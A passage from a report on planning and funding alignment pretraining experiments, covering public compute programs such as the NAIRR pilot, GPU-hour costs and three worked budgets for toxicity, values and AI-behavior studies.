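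Some shortcuts are too similar to the method being tested. Putting web addresses in front of documents resembles conditional training because both teach the model to connect a label with a kind of text. Gao and colleagues repeated Korbak and colleagues' toxicity test and found that starting the prompt with Wikipedia's address made the output less toxic, especially in the model trained with addresses. In a study of conditional training, this shortcut would give every arm, including the baseline, some of the treatment.

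A team can check most of these problems at once by reproducing a known result first. Conditional training reduced average toxicity by 92% in the original study, an effect large enough to detect despite some noise. Training a standard model and a conditional one with three seeds each would take about 11 H100-hours ($31) at the original number of tokens and about 3 H100-hours ($8) with the shorter recipe. If the large drop appears in both, the shorter recipe is good enough to screen new ideas about toxicity. If it appears only in the longer runs, the number of tokens matters and the team should keep the original number. If it appears in neither, the team should go back to AdamW and the older architecture, then add the new parts one at a time until the effect disappears.

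## Public and subsidized computing programs

A study of 6.9-billion-parameter models needs tens of thousands of GPU-hours even when several arms share a run, and few university groups can pay for that at market prices. Governments, companies and charities give some groups free time on shared computers. Such a grant, called an allocation, comes in GPU-hours or credits that work only on particular machines, and it usually has an end date.

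### The NAIRR pilot and its capacity

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of US university research, launched the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) as a two-year pilot in January 2024. NSF's *Democratizing the future of AI R&D* lists ten other federal agencies and 25 companies, nonprofits and foundations as partners, including NVIDIA, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and EleutherAI, the nonprofit behind Pythia. Federal agencies set aside time on computers they already funded, and the other partners contributed cloud computing, data, software and access to finished models.

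CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, estimated the pilot's initial capacity at 3.77 exaFLOPS, or 3.77 × 10¹⁸ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. It compared this to about 5,000 H100 GPUs, which implies 754 trillion operations per second per GPU, roughly the peak of a slower version of the H100. The same capacity equals about 3,800 of the faster SXM version.

Both figures overstate what researchers could use. Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, supplied 87.5% of the capacity and was due to close in October 2024. The other machines combined had the computing power of fewer than 500 H100s. Summit was also a poor fit for small models because it accepted only projects that needed at least a fifth of the machine, or about 5,500 GPUs.

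All these computers had other users too, so CSET also added up the time that NAIRR projects had received by mid-2024, which came to about 3.3 million hours. The total mixes GPU-hours and node-hours (a node is one server, often with several GPUs), so it can't be turned directly into training runs. CSET also converted the hours into operations and got about 3.2 × 10²⁴, leaving out 750,000 hours that weren't tied to a specific machine. An H100 at its peak speed performs 3.56 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so the converted hours were equivalent to about 900,000 H100-hours.

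The GPU rental company Voltage Park later contributed slightly more than that to the pilot, one million H100-hours according to NSF. Those hours would cost $2.74 million at the October 2026 transaction price. The table shows how much alignment pretraining they could cover, counting each GH200-hour as one H100-hour.

| Training | GPU-hours | Number covered by one million hours |
|---|---|---|
| *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, one run at 1.7 billion parameters | 790 | 1,270 |
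| *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, one run at 3 billion parameters | 6,300 | 159 |
| O'Brien and colleagues, one run at 6.9 billion parameters | 15,632 | 64 |
| Tice and colleagues, one run at 6.9 billion parameters | 20,000 | 50 |
| Tice and colleagues, all eleven base models | 90,000 | 11 |
| O'Brien and colleagues, estimate for the whole project | 136,000–238,000 | 4–7 |

Sixty-four runs would be enough for only four to seven projects like the one that produced *Deep Ignorance*. The donation also had to serve medicine, climate science and every other field in the pilot. By the summer of 2026, the pilot had reached about 900 research teams and educators, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). An equal share for each would be about 1,100 hours, enough for one run at 1.7 billion parameters.

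### Who can apply, and for what

Everyone who uses the allocation, including the lead researcher, must work through an eligible organization in the United States, but most machines don't require US citizenship. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* lists universities, nonprofits, government agencies, and startups and small businesses with federal grants as eligible, so a safety research nonprofit can apply without a university partner. Applicants must use an institutional email address.

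*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) describes the three kinds of research award that the NAIRR Pilot gives. The program also gives separate awards for teaching.

| Award | Purpose | Length | Application | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-Up | Testing code and measuring speed on one machine | Up to 3 months | Online form and an optional page | Within 2 weeks |
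| Research | The main experiments | Up to 12 months | Three pages | Within 3 months |
| Deep Partnership | Close work with one company or computing center | Set by the partner | Similar to Research | Set by the partner |

Start-Up awards have a size cap. Applicants for a Research award calculate how many hours they need, and the program may grant fewer or offer a different machine.

Research results must be open. This suits most alignment pretraining studies, which depend on other groups' published models and data. The requirement could be a problem for a team that trains a model on hazardous or deliberately misaligned text and would rather not release the model. Such a team should ask before applying whether it can publish the results while keeping the model private.

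The NAIRR Pilot's calls have become less explicit about safety. The first gave priority to safe, secure and trustworthy AI. One of its example topics was making sure that a model's behavior "aligns with societal values and obeys safety guarantees", which is a fair description of alignment research. The next call, in May 2024, still had a focus area for AI safety, reliability, security and privacy. By 2026, the closest area combined methods for scientific discovery with "interpretability, security and trust". Another area covers open-source models and datasets, so a team that will publish its trained models and its filtered or synthetic text can apply under both.

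### Writing the three pages

The proposal is a request for computing time, not money, and reviewers expect it to be written as one. It has four parts: the scientific goal, the estimate of computing and storage, the support the team will need, and the team's experience. The first two take about a page each. Reviews run on a monthly cycle, and at least two reviewers read each proposal. A committee with a representative from every provider then matches the successful proposals to machines.

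*Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) lists common mistakes in applications, including ignoring the required outline, failing to show that the team has worked at a similar scale, and requesting hours without showing the calculation. Its example of the last mistake is a request for 18,000 node-hours on Lonestar6, a supercomputer in Texas, with four A100s per node. That is 72,000 GPU-hours, but the applicants justified it with earlier experiments that used between 500 and 2,000 GPU-hours each. They didn't say how many new experiments they planned or how these resembled the old ones. The pilot lists only 48 A100s on Lonestar6, so the request would have used all of them for two months.

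A better example starts from a measurement. The applicants had found that training their model once took about 500 A100-hours. They listed four tasks with a total of 200 training runs and asked for 50,000 GPU-hours, plus 25,000 hours on a different type of AI processor. The GPU figure is correct if half the runs go to each machine. (Another example that Michael and Middelkoop call excellent has a small error. At the stated prices, its monthly use of a commercial model would cost $1,375, not $1,335.)

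An alignment pretraining team can write its estimate the same way, multiplying GPU-hours per run by the number of runs and adding separate lines for data preparation, failed runs and testing. A Start-Up award lets the team measure the hours per run on the machine it is asking for.

Teams should apply months before they need the GPUs. According to Argonne's page, proposals submitted by the 15th receive a decision by the end of the month, but Dahan and colleagues allow three months, followed by one to three weeks to set up accounts. If a team first gets a Start-Up award and spends a month on tests, the main experiment may not begin for about five months. The program also wants applicants to be ready to start immediately, so the team should finish the training text and code before submitting the Research proposal. Otherwise, part of the 12 months will go to work that needs no GPUs.

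### Scarce GPUs and long runs

A project with enough awarded hours may still be unable to train a model quickly. In January 2026, Dahan and colleagues listed five federally funded machines with a total of 1,360 H100s or GH200s. The table shows how the 128-GPU run from *Deep Ignorance* would fit on each machine.

| Machine | H100s or GH200s | Share needed for 128 GPUs | Time for 15,632 GPU-hours on all of them |
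|---|---|---|---|
| Vista (Texas) | 608 | 21% | 1.1 days |
| DeltaAI (Illinois) | 456 | 28% | 1.4 days |
| Expanse AI (San Diego) | 136 | 94% | 4.8 days |
| Bridges-2 (Pittsburgh) | 80 | Not possible | 8.1 days |
| Anvil AI (Purdue) | 80 | Not possible | 8.1 days |

Tice and colleagues used 256 GPUs, which would take up 42% of Vista or 56% of DeltaAI. Only these two systems could run such a job without displacing nearly all other users.

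On a shared machine, each job waits in a queue until enough GPUs are free, so large jobs tend to wait longer. Many university supercomputers also stop every job after a day or two. A five-day run would then have to be split into at least three jobs. Each job might have to queue, and each one after the first would need a full checkpoint (about 96 GB) from the previous job.

Using fewer GPUs shortens the wait in the queue but lengthens the run. With 32 GPUs, the same run takes about 20 days of computing, and four arms trained one after another take 81 days. That fits into a 12-month award, but it would not have fitted comfortably into the pilot's first six-month awards if the team also had to prepare data and repeat a failed run. A team with a year available should therefore ask for many hours on a few nodes, provided the model fits in the nodes' memory.

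The committee may move a project from H100s to A100s, which need about 3.2 times as many hours for the same work. The pilot also offers older V100s and RTX 5000s, but the attention software that makes modern training fast needs newer GPUs. A proposal should list the acceptable GPUs and the hours needed on each, so that a move to A100s doesn't cut the experiment to a third of its planned size.

The commercial offers are less dependable. NVIDIA, Amazon and Google had all paused their cloud contributions by September 2025, and Dahan and colleagues still listed them as paused in January 2026.

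### Safety projects that received time

The first round of awards, in 2024, went to 35 projects. According to MeriTalk, 27 of them received time on NSF-funded computers and eight on Department of Energy machines. The Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* lists language model safety and security first among the research areas, followed by privacy and synthetic data.

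An early award went to one of these projects, in which Vivek Srikumar's group at the University of Utah studied whether language models remain reliable and trustworthy after compression, which makes them smaller and cheaper to run. The University of Utah reports that the project received 20,000 hours on Delta, a supercomputer in Illinois. If these are A100-hours, they are equivalent to about 6,300 H100-hours, or 40% of one run in *Deep Ignorance*. Bates says in *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* that the group instead used the newer DeltaAI, where 20,000 GPU-hours would cover 1.3 such runs. In either case, the award was generous for testing finished models but too small for a pretraining study with several arms at 6.9 billion parameters.

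The allocation would go much further on smaller runs. Even 6,300 H100-hours is enough to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens nearly eight times, so a team could train a baseline and one altered arm with three seeds each and have some hours left. Being well known evidently didn't guarantee a large allocation, since Bates mentions another early award of 5,000 hours on Lonestar6 to David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry.

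These awards date from the pilot's first year, and the number of H100s has grown since. Michael and Middelkoop's sample request for 50,000 GPU-hours suggests that larger proposals are now reasonable. But if those are A100-hours, they equal about 15,800 H100-hours, which is still enough for only one of the runs in *Deep Ignorance*.

### Whether NAIRR is now permanent

*NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026), a September post by Granted, which sells grant-writing software, correctly reported that the supercomputing centers in San Diego and Texas would run NAIRR with a five-year, $35 million award. NSF has confirmed that San Diego will lead the new operations center in collaboration with Texas. NSF's announcement doesn't state the amount, but Bruch, writing for the San Diego center, gives the same amount, term and award number as Granted. NSF's original call for bids had offered up to $35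 million for up to five years.

NAIRR's future is not guaranteed, although Government Executive (2026) describes it as becoming a permanent part of NSF's research infrastructure. Under NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), the agency will review NAIRR's operations center after 24 months, and further funding depends on the center's performance, NAIRR's priorities and the money available. Congress had not established NAIRR in law when senators reintroduced a bill to do so in 2026, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*.

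The center may not spend the award on buying or running the computers that researchers use. The money, about $7 million a year, pays for user support, training, coordination between the providers and a single website for applications. This should make NAIRR easier to use, but it adds no GPU-hours, which still depend on separately funded supercomputers and on donations.

Granted also gives NAIRR's capacity as 3.77 exaFLOPS, citing NSF. This matches CSET's 2024 estimate, most of which came from Summit. The 1,360 newer GPUs listed in January 2026 have a combined peak of about 1.35 exaFLOPS, not counting A100s and older hardware. That is nearly three times the capacity of the original machines excluding Summit, but just over a third of the 3.77 exaFLOPS figure.

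Bates reports that Horizon, a supercomputer in Texas due to start operating in 2026, will have 100 times the AI computing capability of NSF's largest existing system. Granted says that a Deep Partnership will give selected teams thousands of GB200 GPUs from the facility that includes Horizon, but NSF's announcement of the operations center doesn't mention this, so the offer needs confirming before anyone plans around it. NSF has also announced $100 million for up to ten regional computing hubs. NSF's money will pay for coordination, training and teaching materials, while universities, states, companies and charities in each region are supposed to supply the computers.

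### Other American allocations

ACCESS, another NSF program, allocates time on many of the same supercomputers to researchers in any field. Applicants don't need an existing research grant. ACCESS has four tiers, Explore, Discover, Accelerate and Maximize. Explore requires only a short description, while Maximize requires a full proposal and competitive review. Awards come as credits, which researchers exchange for hours on a machine they choose, at a rate that depends on the machine. A team needs to know that rate to decide which tier to apply for.

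An Explore award is probably the quickest way to time a training run or repeat an experiment with 124-million-parameter models. A project that isn't clearly about AI research can apply to ACCESS but not to NAIRR. ACCESS's future is less certain than NAIRR's, because NSF's current award for running ACCESS ends in 2027 (Allen and Taufer, 2026, *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*).

The Department of Energy has the largest public supercomputers in the United States. Its main competition, INCITE, is for projects that need a large part of a machine. It accepts proposals once a year, including from researchers outside the country. A second annual competition, ALCC, favors work related to the department's mission. Each computing center also has a discretionary program for smaller projects, which accepts proposals year-round and is the realistic starting point for a new team.

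Two of the department's largest machines, Frontier and Aurora, use AMD and Intel GPUs respectively, while most of the recipes described so far were written for NVIDIA GPUs. Moving the code to AMD or Intel GPUs can take weeks, and it may run at a quite different speed there. Perlmutter, at a department center in California, has A100s and is easier to use, but it mainly serves research that the department funds.

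### Britain, the European Union and Switzerland

The UK's AI Research Resource combines Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 GH200s, with Dawn in Cambridge, which uses Intel GPUs. Tice and colleagues used 256 of Isambard-AI's GPUs, less than 5% of the machine. Their eleven base models took 90,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to about 16 hours on the whole machine, so a national machine of this size could support many such studies a year.

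The resource is open to UK-based researchers, and some calls also accept small companies. Its entry-level route, introduced in 2025, offers up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months. That is half of what one full run by Tice and colleagues needs, but enough for 12 runs of the smaller model in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. It would also cover about 39 repetitions of the experiment in which Tice and colleagues added alignment documents in the last billion tokens and then did the usual post-training. Larger projects have to compete in separate calls, and the government often chooses the theme.

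EuroHPC, a joint body of the European Union and participating countries, allocates time on supercomputers such as LUMI in Finland, Leonardo in Italy and JUPITER in Germany. Applicants must normally work in a participating country. Small awards for testing and development are available throughout the year, and larger ones go through scientific review at fixed dates. In 2025 EuroHPC added faster routes for companies developing AI, with limits of 5,000 and 50,000 GPU-hours and a separate process for larger requests. On H100s, the higher limit would cover three runs in *Deep Ignorance*. But LUMI has AMD GPUs and Leonardo has a version of the A100, so a GPU-hour on either provides much less computation than one on JUPITER, which has GH200s.

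The Alps supercomputer in Lugano, Switzerland, has more than 10,000 GH200s. In 2025 Swiss universities used it to train Apertus, a family of open language models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The Swiss AI Initiative, led by the country's two federal technical universities, distributes part of the machine's time through calls for proposals, for which a foreign team will usually need a Swiss partner. Alps is especially well suited to alignment pretraining because local groups have already trained large models on it and published the software, which makes setting up a first run much less risky.

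### The Center for AI Safety's cluster and company credits

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, created a cluster of 256 A100s for safety researchers in 2023. Safety projects there don't have to compete with projects in fields like climate modeling or drug discovery, and researchers outside the United States can use it. But the cluster is small for pretraining. At the same utilization, one run in *Deep Ignorance* would take about 50,000 A100-hours, or eight days on the entire cluster. It is better suited to finetuning, testing finished models, and pretraining models with up to about 1 billion parameters. Applicants should check whether it is accepting new groups before they plan around it.

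AI companies also give researchers free access, usually to their finished models. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten programs, six of them run by AI companies. These include credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for using their models through software, and free or discounted subscriptions for scientists. Researchers can't use any of these to pretrain a new model, but they can use them to write synthetic documents and to have a commercial model judge test answers. At the $15 per million tokens that Michael and Middelkoop give for the output of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the 500 million synthetic tokens for a late-insertion experiment would cost $7,500. A team should first check that the company's terms allow training on its models' output.

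Cloud credits are more flexible, since researchers can use them to rent GPUs. Stanford, for example, offers its researchers grants of Google Cloud credits. But the amount of GPU time they buy depends on the provider's price. At Google's July 2026 rate of about $11 per H100-hour, $10,000 of credits buys around 900 hours, enough for a single run of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. At the October transaction price, the same amount in cash would have bought about 3,650 hours elsewhere.

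### Who gets the time

Many academics have too little hardware of their own to run any of the larger studies without an allocation from a public or subsidized program. Allen and Taufer cite a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at once and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. On four H100s, one run in *Deep Ignorance* would take more than five months.

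ACCESS has served more than 2,000 institutions, and NAIRR went from 150 awards in October 2024 to about 900 teams and educators in all 50 states by mid-2026. However, the number of states is a weak measure of access, since one award to a leading university in each state would be enough to reach 50.

Allen and Taufer report that from 2014 to 2023, before NAIRR, the most research-intensive US universities (known as R1) had about 71% of the users of national computing resources and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. Their users each received, on average, only about 1.2 times as much time as users elsewhere, so R1 universities used most of the time mainly because they had most of the users. This is partly to be expected, because R1 universities employ many of the researchers who need supercomputers. Judging whether the programs favor them would require knowing how many researchers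 elsewhere wanted time, how many applied and how many the programs rejected.

NAIRR's reviewers consider whether a team has worked at a similar scale, which a team that has never had access to 100 GPUs can't show. A Start-Up award helps the team prove that its code works and measure how fast it runs, but doesn't give it a record of large runs. The criterion is useful because an inexperienced team could waste 50,000 GPU-hours that another group would have used well. A fair compromise would be to give newcomers enough computing time for one modest run and release the rest when it succeeds.

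Short deadlines also favor established groups. Allen and Taufer mention a $293 million Department of Energy program for AI in science that gave applicants about six weeks for the first phase. A university with grant-writing staff and existing partners can meet that deadline much more easily than a professor with a heavy teaching load. Computing departments at R1 universities in states that receive little federal research money spend a median of $6.1 million a year on research, compared with $14.9 million at other R1 universities. Allen and Taufer suggest that researchers in those states may find it easier to join large projects than to lead them.

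Winning an award doesn't always lead to research. Lavinda received a 25-seat workspace for her lab from an AI provider, but her university required approval even for free AI tools. Eighteen days after she requested it, she had only an automated receipt. This is a single self-reported case, and 18 days is not very long for a university. Lavinda also reviewed the ten programs, using AI models to classify their public documents. She found that six didn't specify how long access lasts, and seven published no measure of whether recipients used their awards or what came of them. NAIRR requires progress and final reports, so it could publish how many of its allocated hours teams used, which would measure access better than the number of awards.

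These programs are also often criticized as too small. They are clearly too small for training models that compete with the largest commercial ones. CSET noted that Meta alone planned to have 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024, about 70 times CSET's estimate of the pilot's entire capacity. Alignment pretraining needs much less. The 1,360 newer GPUs available through NAIRR could provide almost 12 million GPU-hours a year if they ran without interruption. A tenth of that would be enough for 13 studies with as much pretraining as Tice and colleagues' eleven models. At this scale, the limit is the share of GPU-hours allocated to pretraining experiments and the size of each award. If every project received an award like Srikumar's, no project's award would be enough for even one of those studies.

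## Three worked budgets

The three plans below would cost about $123, about $16,900, and between $134,000 and $170,000. These totals use the transaction price of $2.74 per H100-hour that EconoTimes gave for mid-October 2026, and count a GH200-hour as an H100-hour. Each plan also has a total at $1.75 per hour, a price that was realistic only in late 2025. One-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, according to Akash Network, a GPU rental marketplace.

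A team that rents for only a few days may pay more than either price. On 10 October 2026, IntuitionLabs found H100s at $3.99 an hour from the cloud companies Lambda and Runpod, and at $5.97 in Amazon's prepaid blocks.

### The decision rule

A team should find the smallest model on which the untreated arm shows the behavior before dividing the budget between arms, seeds and model size, because a method can't reduce a behavior that the untreated arm doesn't show.

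A team may be able to find that size without training any models. The eight Pythia sizes are public, with 154 checkpoints each, so the team can run its test on them to see at what size and after how many tokens the behavior appears. Different training text could shift the answer somewhat. O'Brien and colleagues used a similar rule to set the length of training, stopping once the unfiltered model reached 50% on their biology test.

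The behavior also has to be common enough to measure a change. If the untreated model shows it in a share p of test questions and the treated model in a share q, the number of questions needed is about

n = 8 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

This number of questions gives roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a fall from 45% to 35% takes about 380 questions, while detecting a fall from 45% to 43% takes about 9,900. The formula accounts only for chance differences in which questions are in the test, not for variation between training runs.

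That variation is why each arm needs several seeds. If two arms are really equal, the chance that all three seeds of a particular arm score higher than all three seeds of the other is 1 in 20. With two seeds per arm it is 1 in 6, and with one it is 1 in 2.

A team should spend its budget first on the arms its question requires, then on enough seeds to trust the main comparison, and only then on a model larger than the smallest suitable one. Model size comes last because doubling it at a fixed number of tokens per parameter takes as much compute as quadrupling the number of runs.

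### Small: toxicity at 124 million parameters

| Line | Plan |
|---|---|
| Question | Does conditional training reduce toxic output more than filtering does? |
| Outcome measure | Average toxicity score of 40,960 generated texts per model |
| Arms and seeds | Standard, filtered and conditional; three seeds each |
| Model and text | 124 million parameters, 3.32 billion tokens |
| Nine final runs | 25 H100-hours |
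| Six runs to check the learning rate | 17 H100-hours |
| Labeling the training text | 2 H100-hours |
| Generating and scoring texts | 1 H100-hour |
| Total | 45 H100-hours: $123, or $79 at $1.75 |
| Source of compute | One rented GPU or a small test allocation |
| Result that justifies the medium budget | One method wins in all three seeds without losing general ability, and the next question needs a model that can answer questions |

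Each run takes 2.47 × 10¹⁸ operations. At 25% utilization an H100 performs 247 trillion operations per second, so a run takes about 10,000 seconds, or 2.8 hours. The nine final runs alone cost $68, or $44 at $1.75 per GPU-hour. One GPU could finish the project in two days, and the faster contest code would shorten that.

The search for settings can be this short because Korbak and colleagues published their best settings. On the toxicity task, the standard, filtered and conditional arms all did best with a learning rate of 0.0005 and batches of 64 sequences. The plan therefore includes only one higher and one lower learning rate for each arm. A team testing a new objective would have no published starting point and might need ten times as many runs.

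The original study's 4,096 texts per model are more than enough to distinguish conditional training from standard training, but this plan also compares two methods that both work. If one scored 0.0011 and the other 0.0022, the random error with 4,096 texts could be almost as large as the difference. Ten times as many texts would cut the error by a factor of about three, and a model this small can generate them in minutes.

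The same classifier labels the training text and scores the output, so a method could do well by avoiding only the kinds of toxicity that this classifier recognizes. More texts won't fix this, but scoring the output with a second, unrelated classifier would help and adds almost no compute. General ability also needs a different measure, because OpenAI no longer offers the GPT-3 model used in the original comparison. LAMBADA, which tests how well a model predicts a passage's last word, is a good substitute. In the original study, conditional training slightly outperformed standard training on LAMBADA.

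The larger budget makes sense when the team wants to study refusals or values, which a 124-million-parameter model can't show. If conditional training gets the best result on the toxicity test, that alone is no reason to repeat the test on a larger model.

### Medium: values at 1.7 billion parameters

| Line | Plan |
|---|---|
| Question | Do comments about values change a model's choices, and do they have to fit the text around them? |
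| Outcome measure | Share of 678 four-option questions answered in line with a written constitution |
| Arms and seeds | Standard, filtered, comments, and the same comments on the wrong documents; one seed each |
| Model and text | 1.7 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens |
| Four final runs | 3,160 GH200-hours |
| Writing 10 million comments | 2,630 GH200-hours |
| Writing post-training conversations | 160 GH200-hours |
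| Evaluation, including jailbreaks | 100 GH200-hours |
| Post-training | 60 GH200-hours |
| Scoring the text for harmful content | 50 GH200-hours |
| Total | 6,160 GH200-hours: $16,900, or $10,800 at $1.75 |
| Source of compute | An entry-level national allocation |
| Result that justifies the large budget | A lead of at least 8 points that holds with a second seed, then an effect on unfamiliar dilemmas at 3 billion parameters |

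The hours for training and writing come from *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. The four final runs cost $8,700, or $5,500 at $1.75 an hour. GH200s can be cheaper than H100s, and GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* listed them from $2.29 an hour. At that price, the whole budget would fall to about $14,100.

Writing the comments takes 83% as much GPU time as all four training runs. A pilot batch of 10 million comments, enough for 100 billion tokens of training text, took 2,631 GPU-hours. Scoring 1.15 trillion tokens for harmful content took only 579 GPU-hours, so scoring the amount of text in this plan would take about 50.

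The choice of writing model matters more than almost any other decision in this budget. Before choosing one, the researchers estimated that open models would need between 10,800 GPU-hours (OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b) and 1.7 million (Kimi K2.5) for 102 million documents. They chose a version of Qwen3.5, and an automated judge accepted 95.4% of its comments, compared with 90.6% for gpt-oss-120b. For 10 million comments, gpt-oss-120b would need about 1,060 GPU-hours and save about $4,300. That might be a good trade for a first experiment, although the gap in quality was wider on harmful documents.

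A team that is happy with the researchers' constitution can use their released data and skip the writing and scoring, which lowers the total to 3,320 GPU-hours, or $9,100.

The arm with mismatched comments is a control. If it does as well as the arm with matching comments, the benefit comes from training on many statements about values, and the writer model doesn't need to respond to each document. This arm reuses the matching arm's comments, so it adds only a training run. A control with neutral summaries would take another 2,600 hours of writing. That control is also less necessary, because in the original study models trained with summaries did little better on the constitution questions than the standard model.

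With 678 questions, the test can reliably detect a difference of about 8 points between two models. A harder subset has only 217 questions, so it can reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more. At this model size, the early arm leads the late arm by 7 points on that subset, or about 15 questions, which is too small a difference to detect reliably. Comparing the models question by question would make the test somewhat more sensitive, and writing more hard questions would help further.

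This budget doesn't use the moral dilemmas as its main measure, because the comments improved on the standard model by only about 2 points at 1.7 billion parameters, compared with 18 points at 3 billion. This limits the decision rule, because a model large enough to show a behavior can still be too small, or trained on too little text, to show that a method changes it. A method that improves the constitution score but not the dilemma score is worth testing once at a larger size before the team drops it.

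That test can cost much less than the large budget. A second seed for the standard and comment arms would take 1,580 GPU-hours ($4,300) and show whether the first result was luck. Two arms at 3 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens would then take 12,600 GPU-hours ($34,500). A team with its own constitution would also need new comments for that much text, which would add about 13,000 GPU-hours and about double the cost.

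### Large: two methods at 6.9 billion parameters

| Line | Plan |
|---|---|
| Question | Which changes a model's choices more, comments about values or documents about well-behaved AI? |
| Outcome measure | Share of harmful choices in 1,503 scenarios that the AI documents don't cover |
| Arms and seeds | Standard, comments, AI documents; one seed each |
| Model and text | 6.9 billion parameters, 550 billion tokens |
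| Three final runs | 47,000–60,000 H100-hours |
| Post-training, evaluation and timing tests | 2,000 H100-hours |
| Total | 49,000–62,000 H100-hours: $134,000–$170,000, or $86,000–$109,000 at $1.75 |
| Source of compute | A competitive national award |
| Result that justifies a larger model | An effect that survives both kinds of post-training and a second seed, and is at least as large as at 3 billion parameters |

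The three final runs alone cost $128,000 to $164,000, or $82,000 to $105,000 at $1.75 an hour. The low end of each range is based on the 15,632 hours per run that O'Brien and colleagues reported, and the high end on the 20,000 hours from Tice and colleagues.

Each method had a large effect in its own study, but the studies used different training text, tests and post-training, so their results don't show which method is better. Training both arms on the same text in the same order would show this.

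Both teams have released their synthetic text. The released comments belong to a particular 500-billion-token sample of web text, so all three arms should use that sample. A team that wrote its own comments would need another 13,000 GPU-hours or more, nearly as many as a fourth arm would take.

A fair comparison needs two adjustments. Comments lose much of their effect on the dilemmas when the post-training answers don't match their voice, so each model should go through both kinds of post-training. The AI scenarios come from the same literature as the AI documents, which probably favors the AI-document arm, and testing every model on the moral dilemmas too would help correct for this. With 1,503 scenarios and the 40% baseline rate that Tice and colleagues found, the main test can detect a difference of about 5 percentage points.

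The total is a minimum, because it excludes failed runs and second seeds. Even a team that copies a tested recipe should plan for about twice the hours of the final runs, or 94,000 to 120,000. That would cost $257,000 to $329,000, well below the $476,000 contract behind *Deep Ignorance*.

A cheaper version would start from the published unfiltered model and add the new text only in midtraining. Three arms at about 2,200 GPU-hours each would take 6,600 GPU-hours and cost $18,000, about as much as the medium budget. This version would not measure the effect of training on the new text from the beginning.

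### How the totals change

The table gives GPU-hours and their cost at $2.74 each. "Utilization halves" applies only to pretraining. A failed run is one the team must repeat from the start.

| Change | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 45 ($123) | 6,160 ($16,900) | 49,000–62,000 ($134,000–$170,000) |
| Utilization halves | 87 ($238) | 9,320 ($25,500) | 96,000–122,000 ($262,000–$334,000) |
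| One run fails | 48 ($132) | 6,950 ($19,000) | 65,000–82,000 ($177,000–$225,000) |
| One seed added to every arm | 53 ($145) | 9,320 ($25,500) | 96,000–122,000 ($262,000–$334,000) |

A wrong guess about utilization is the easiest of these problems to prevent. A team can time its code on the machine and number of GPUs it will use for training. The resulting estimate should hold, because the standard deviation of the speed per GPU across O'Brien and colleagues' training runs was only 0.3% of the average. Without that test, the large budget could be wrong by more than $100,000.

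A failed run adds 7% to the small budget but about a third to the large one. Ordinary crashes lose little work if the software saves checkpoints regularly. The failures that waste the most computing time are mistakes in the text or code that nobody notices until the end, such as comments missing from half the documents. Reading a few hundred training sequences exactly as the model receives them takes an afternoon and could save 20,000 GPU-hours.

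The small budget needs no formal allocation in any of these cases. Britain's entry-level route, which offers up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months, would still cover the medium plan if utilization halved or if the team added a seed to every arm, but not if both happened. If the sample NAIRR request for 50,000 GPU-hours is measured in A100-hours, the large plan needs three to four times that amount.

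A team with a large award should finish the standard arm and the more promising altered arm before starting the third. If the hours run out, the team will still have one complete comparison instead of three unfinished models.

### A checklist for judging a budget

1. **Recalculate the hours.** Multiply six by the parameters and tokens, then divide by the GPU's speed. If the result implies more than about 45% utilization on H100s, ask for a timing test. Check that the peak speed is 989 trillion FLOP/s and not the advertised 1,979 trillion.
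2. **Look for the behavior in the baseline.** The plan should cite a test of an untreated model of similar size and training length. A result from a much larger model isn't enough.
3. **Work out the smallest detectable effect.** Use the number of test questions and compare the answer with effects in earlier studies. Error bars over prompts or generated answers don't measure differences between seeds.
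4. **Ask what each arm rules out.** Cut an arm if no possible result from it would change the conclusion. Add one if an obvious alternative explanation has no control.
5. **Compare the searches for settings.** Every arm with a different objective, including the baseline, should get the same number of trial runs.
6. **Find the cost of the data.** Writing synthetic text can take almost as long as training on it. The plan should name the writing model and its measured speed, or say which released data it will reuse.
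7. **Check for shared training.** Arms that differ only near the end should branch from one run. Ask whether a published model could replace the baseline, and what differences that would introduce.
8. **Add one failed run.** If the project can't survive repeating its most expensive run, the team should cut an arm or use a smaller model.
9. **Check the price and the machine.** GPU-hours need a GPU type, and dollars need a date and a source. S&P Global Energy's daily assessments are one place to look up the current price. For an allocation, make sure that the runs and the time in the queue fit before the end date.
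10. **Read the stopping rule.** The team should state before training which result would lead to a larger model and which would end the project.
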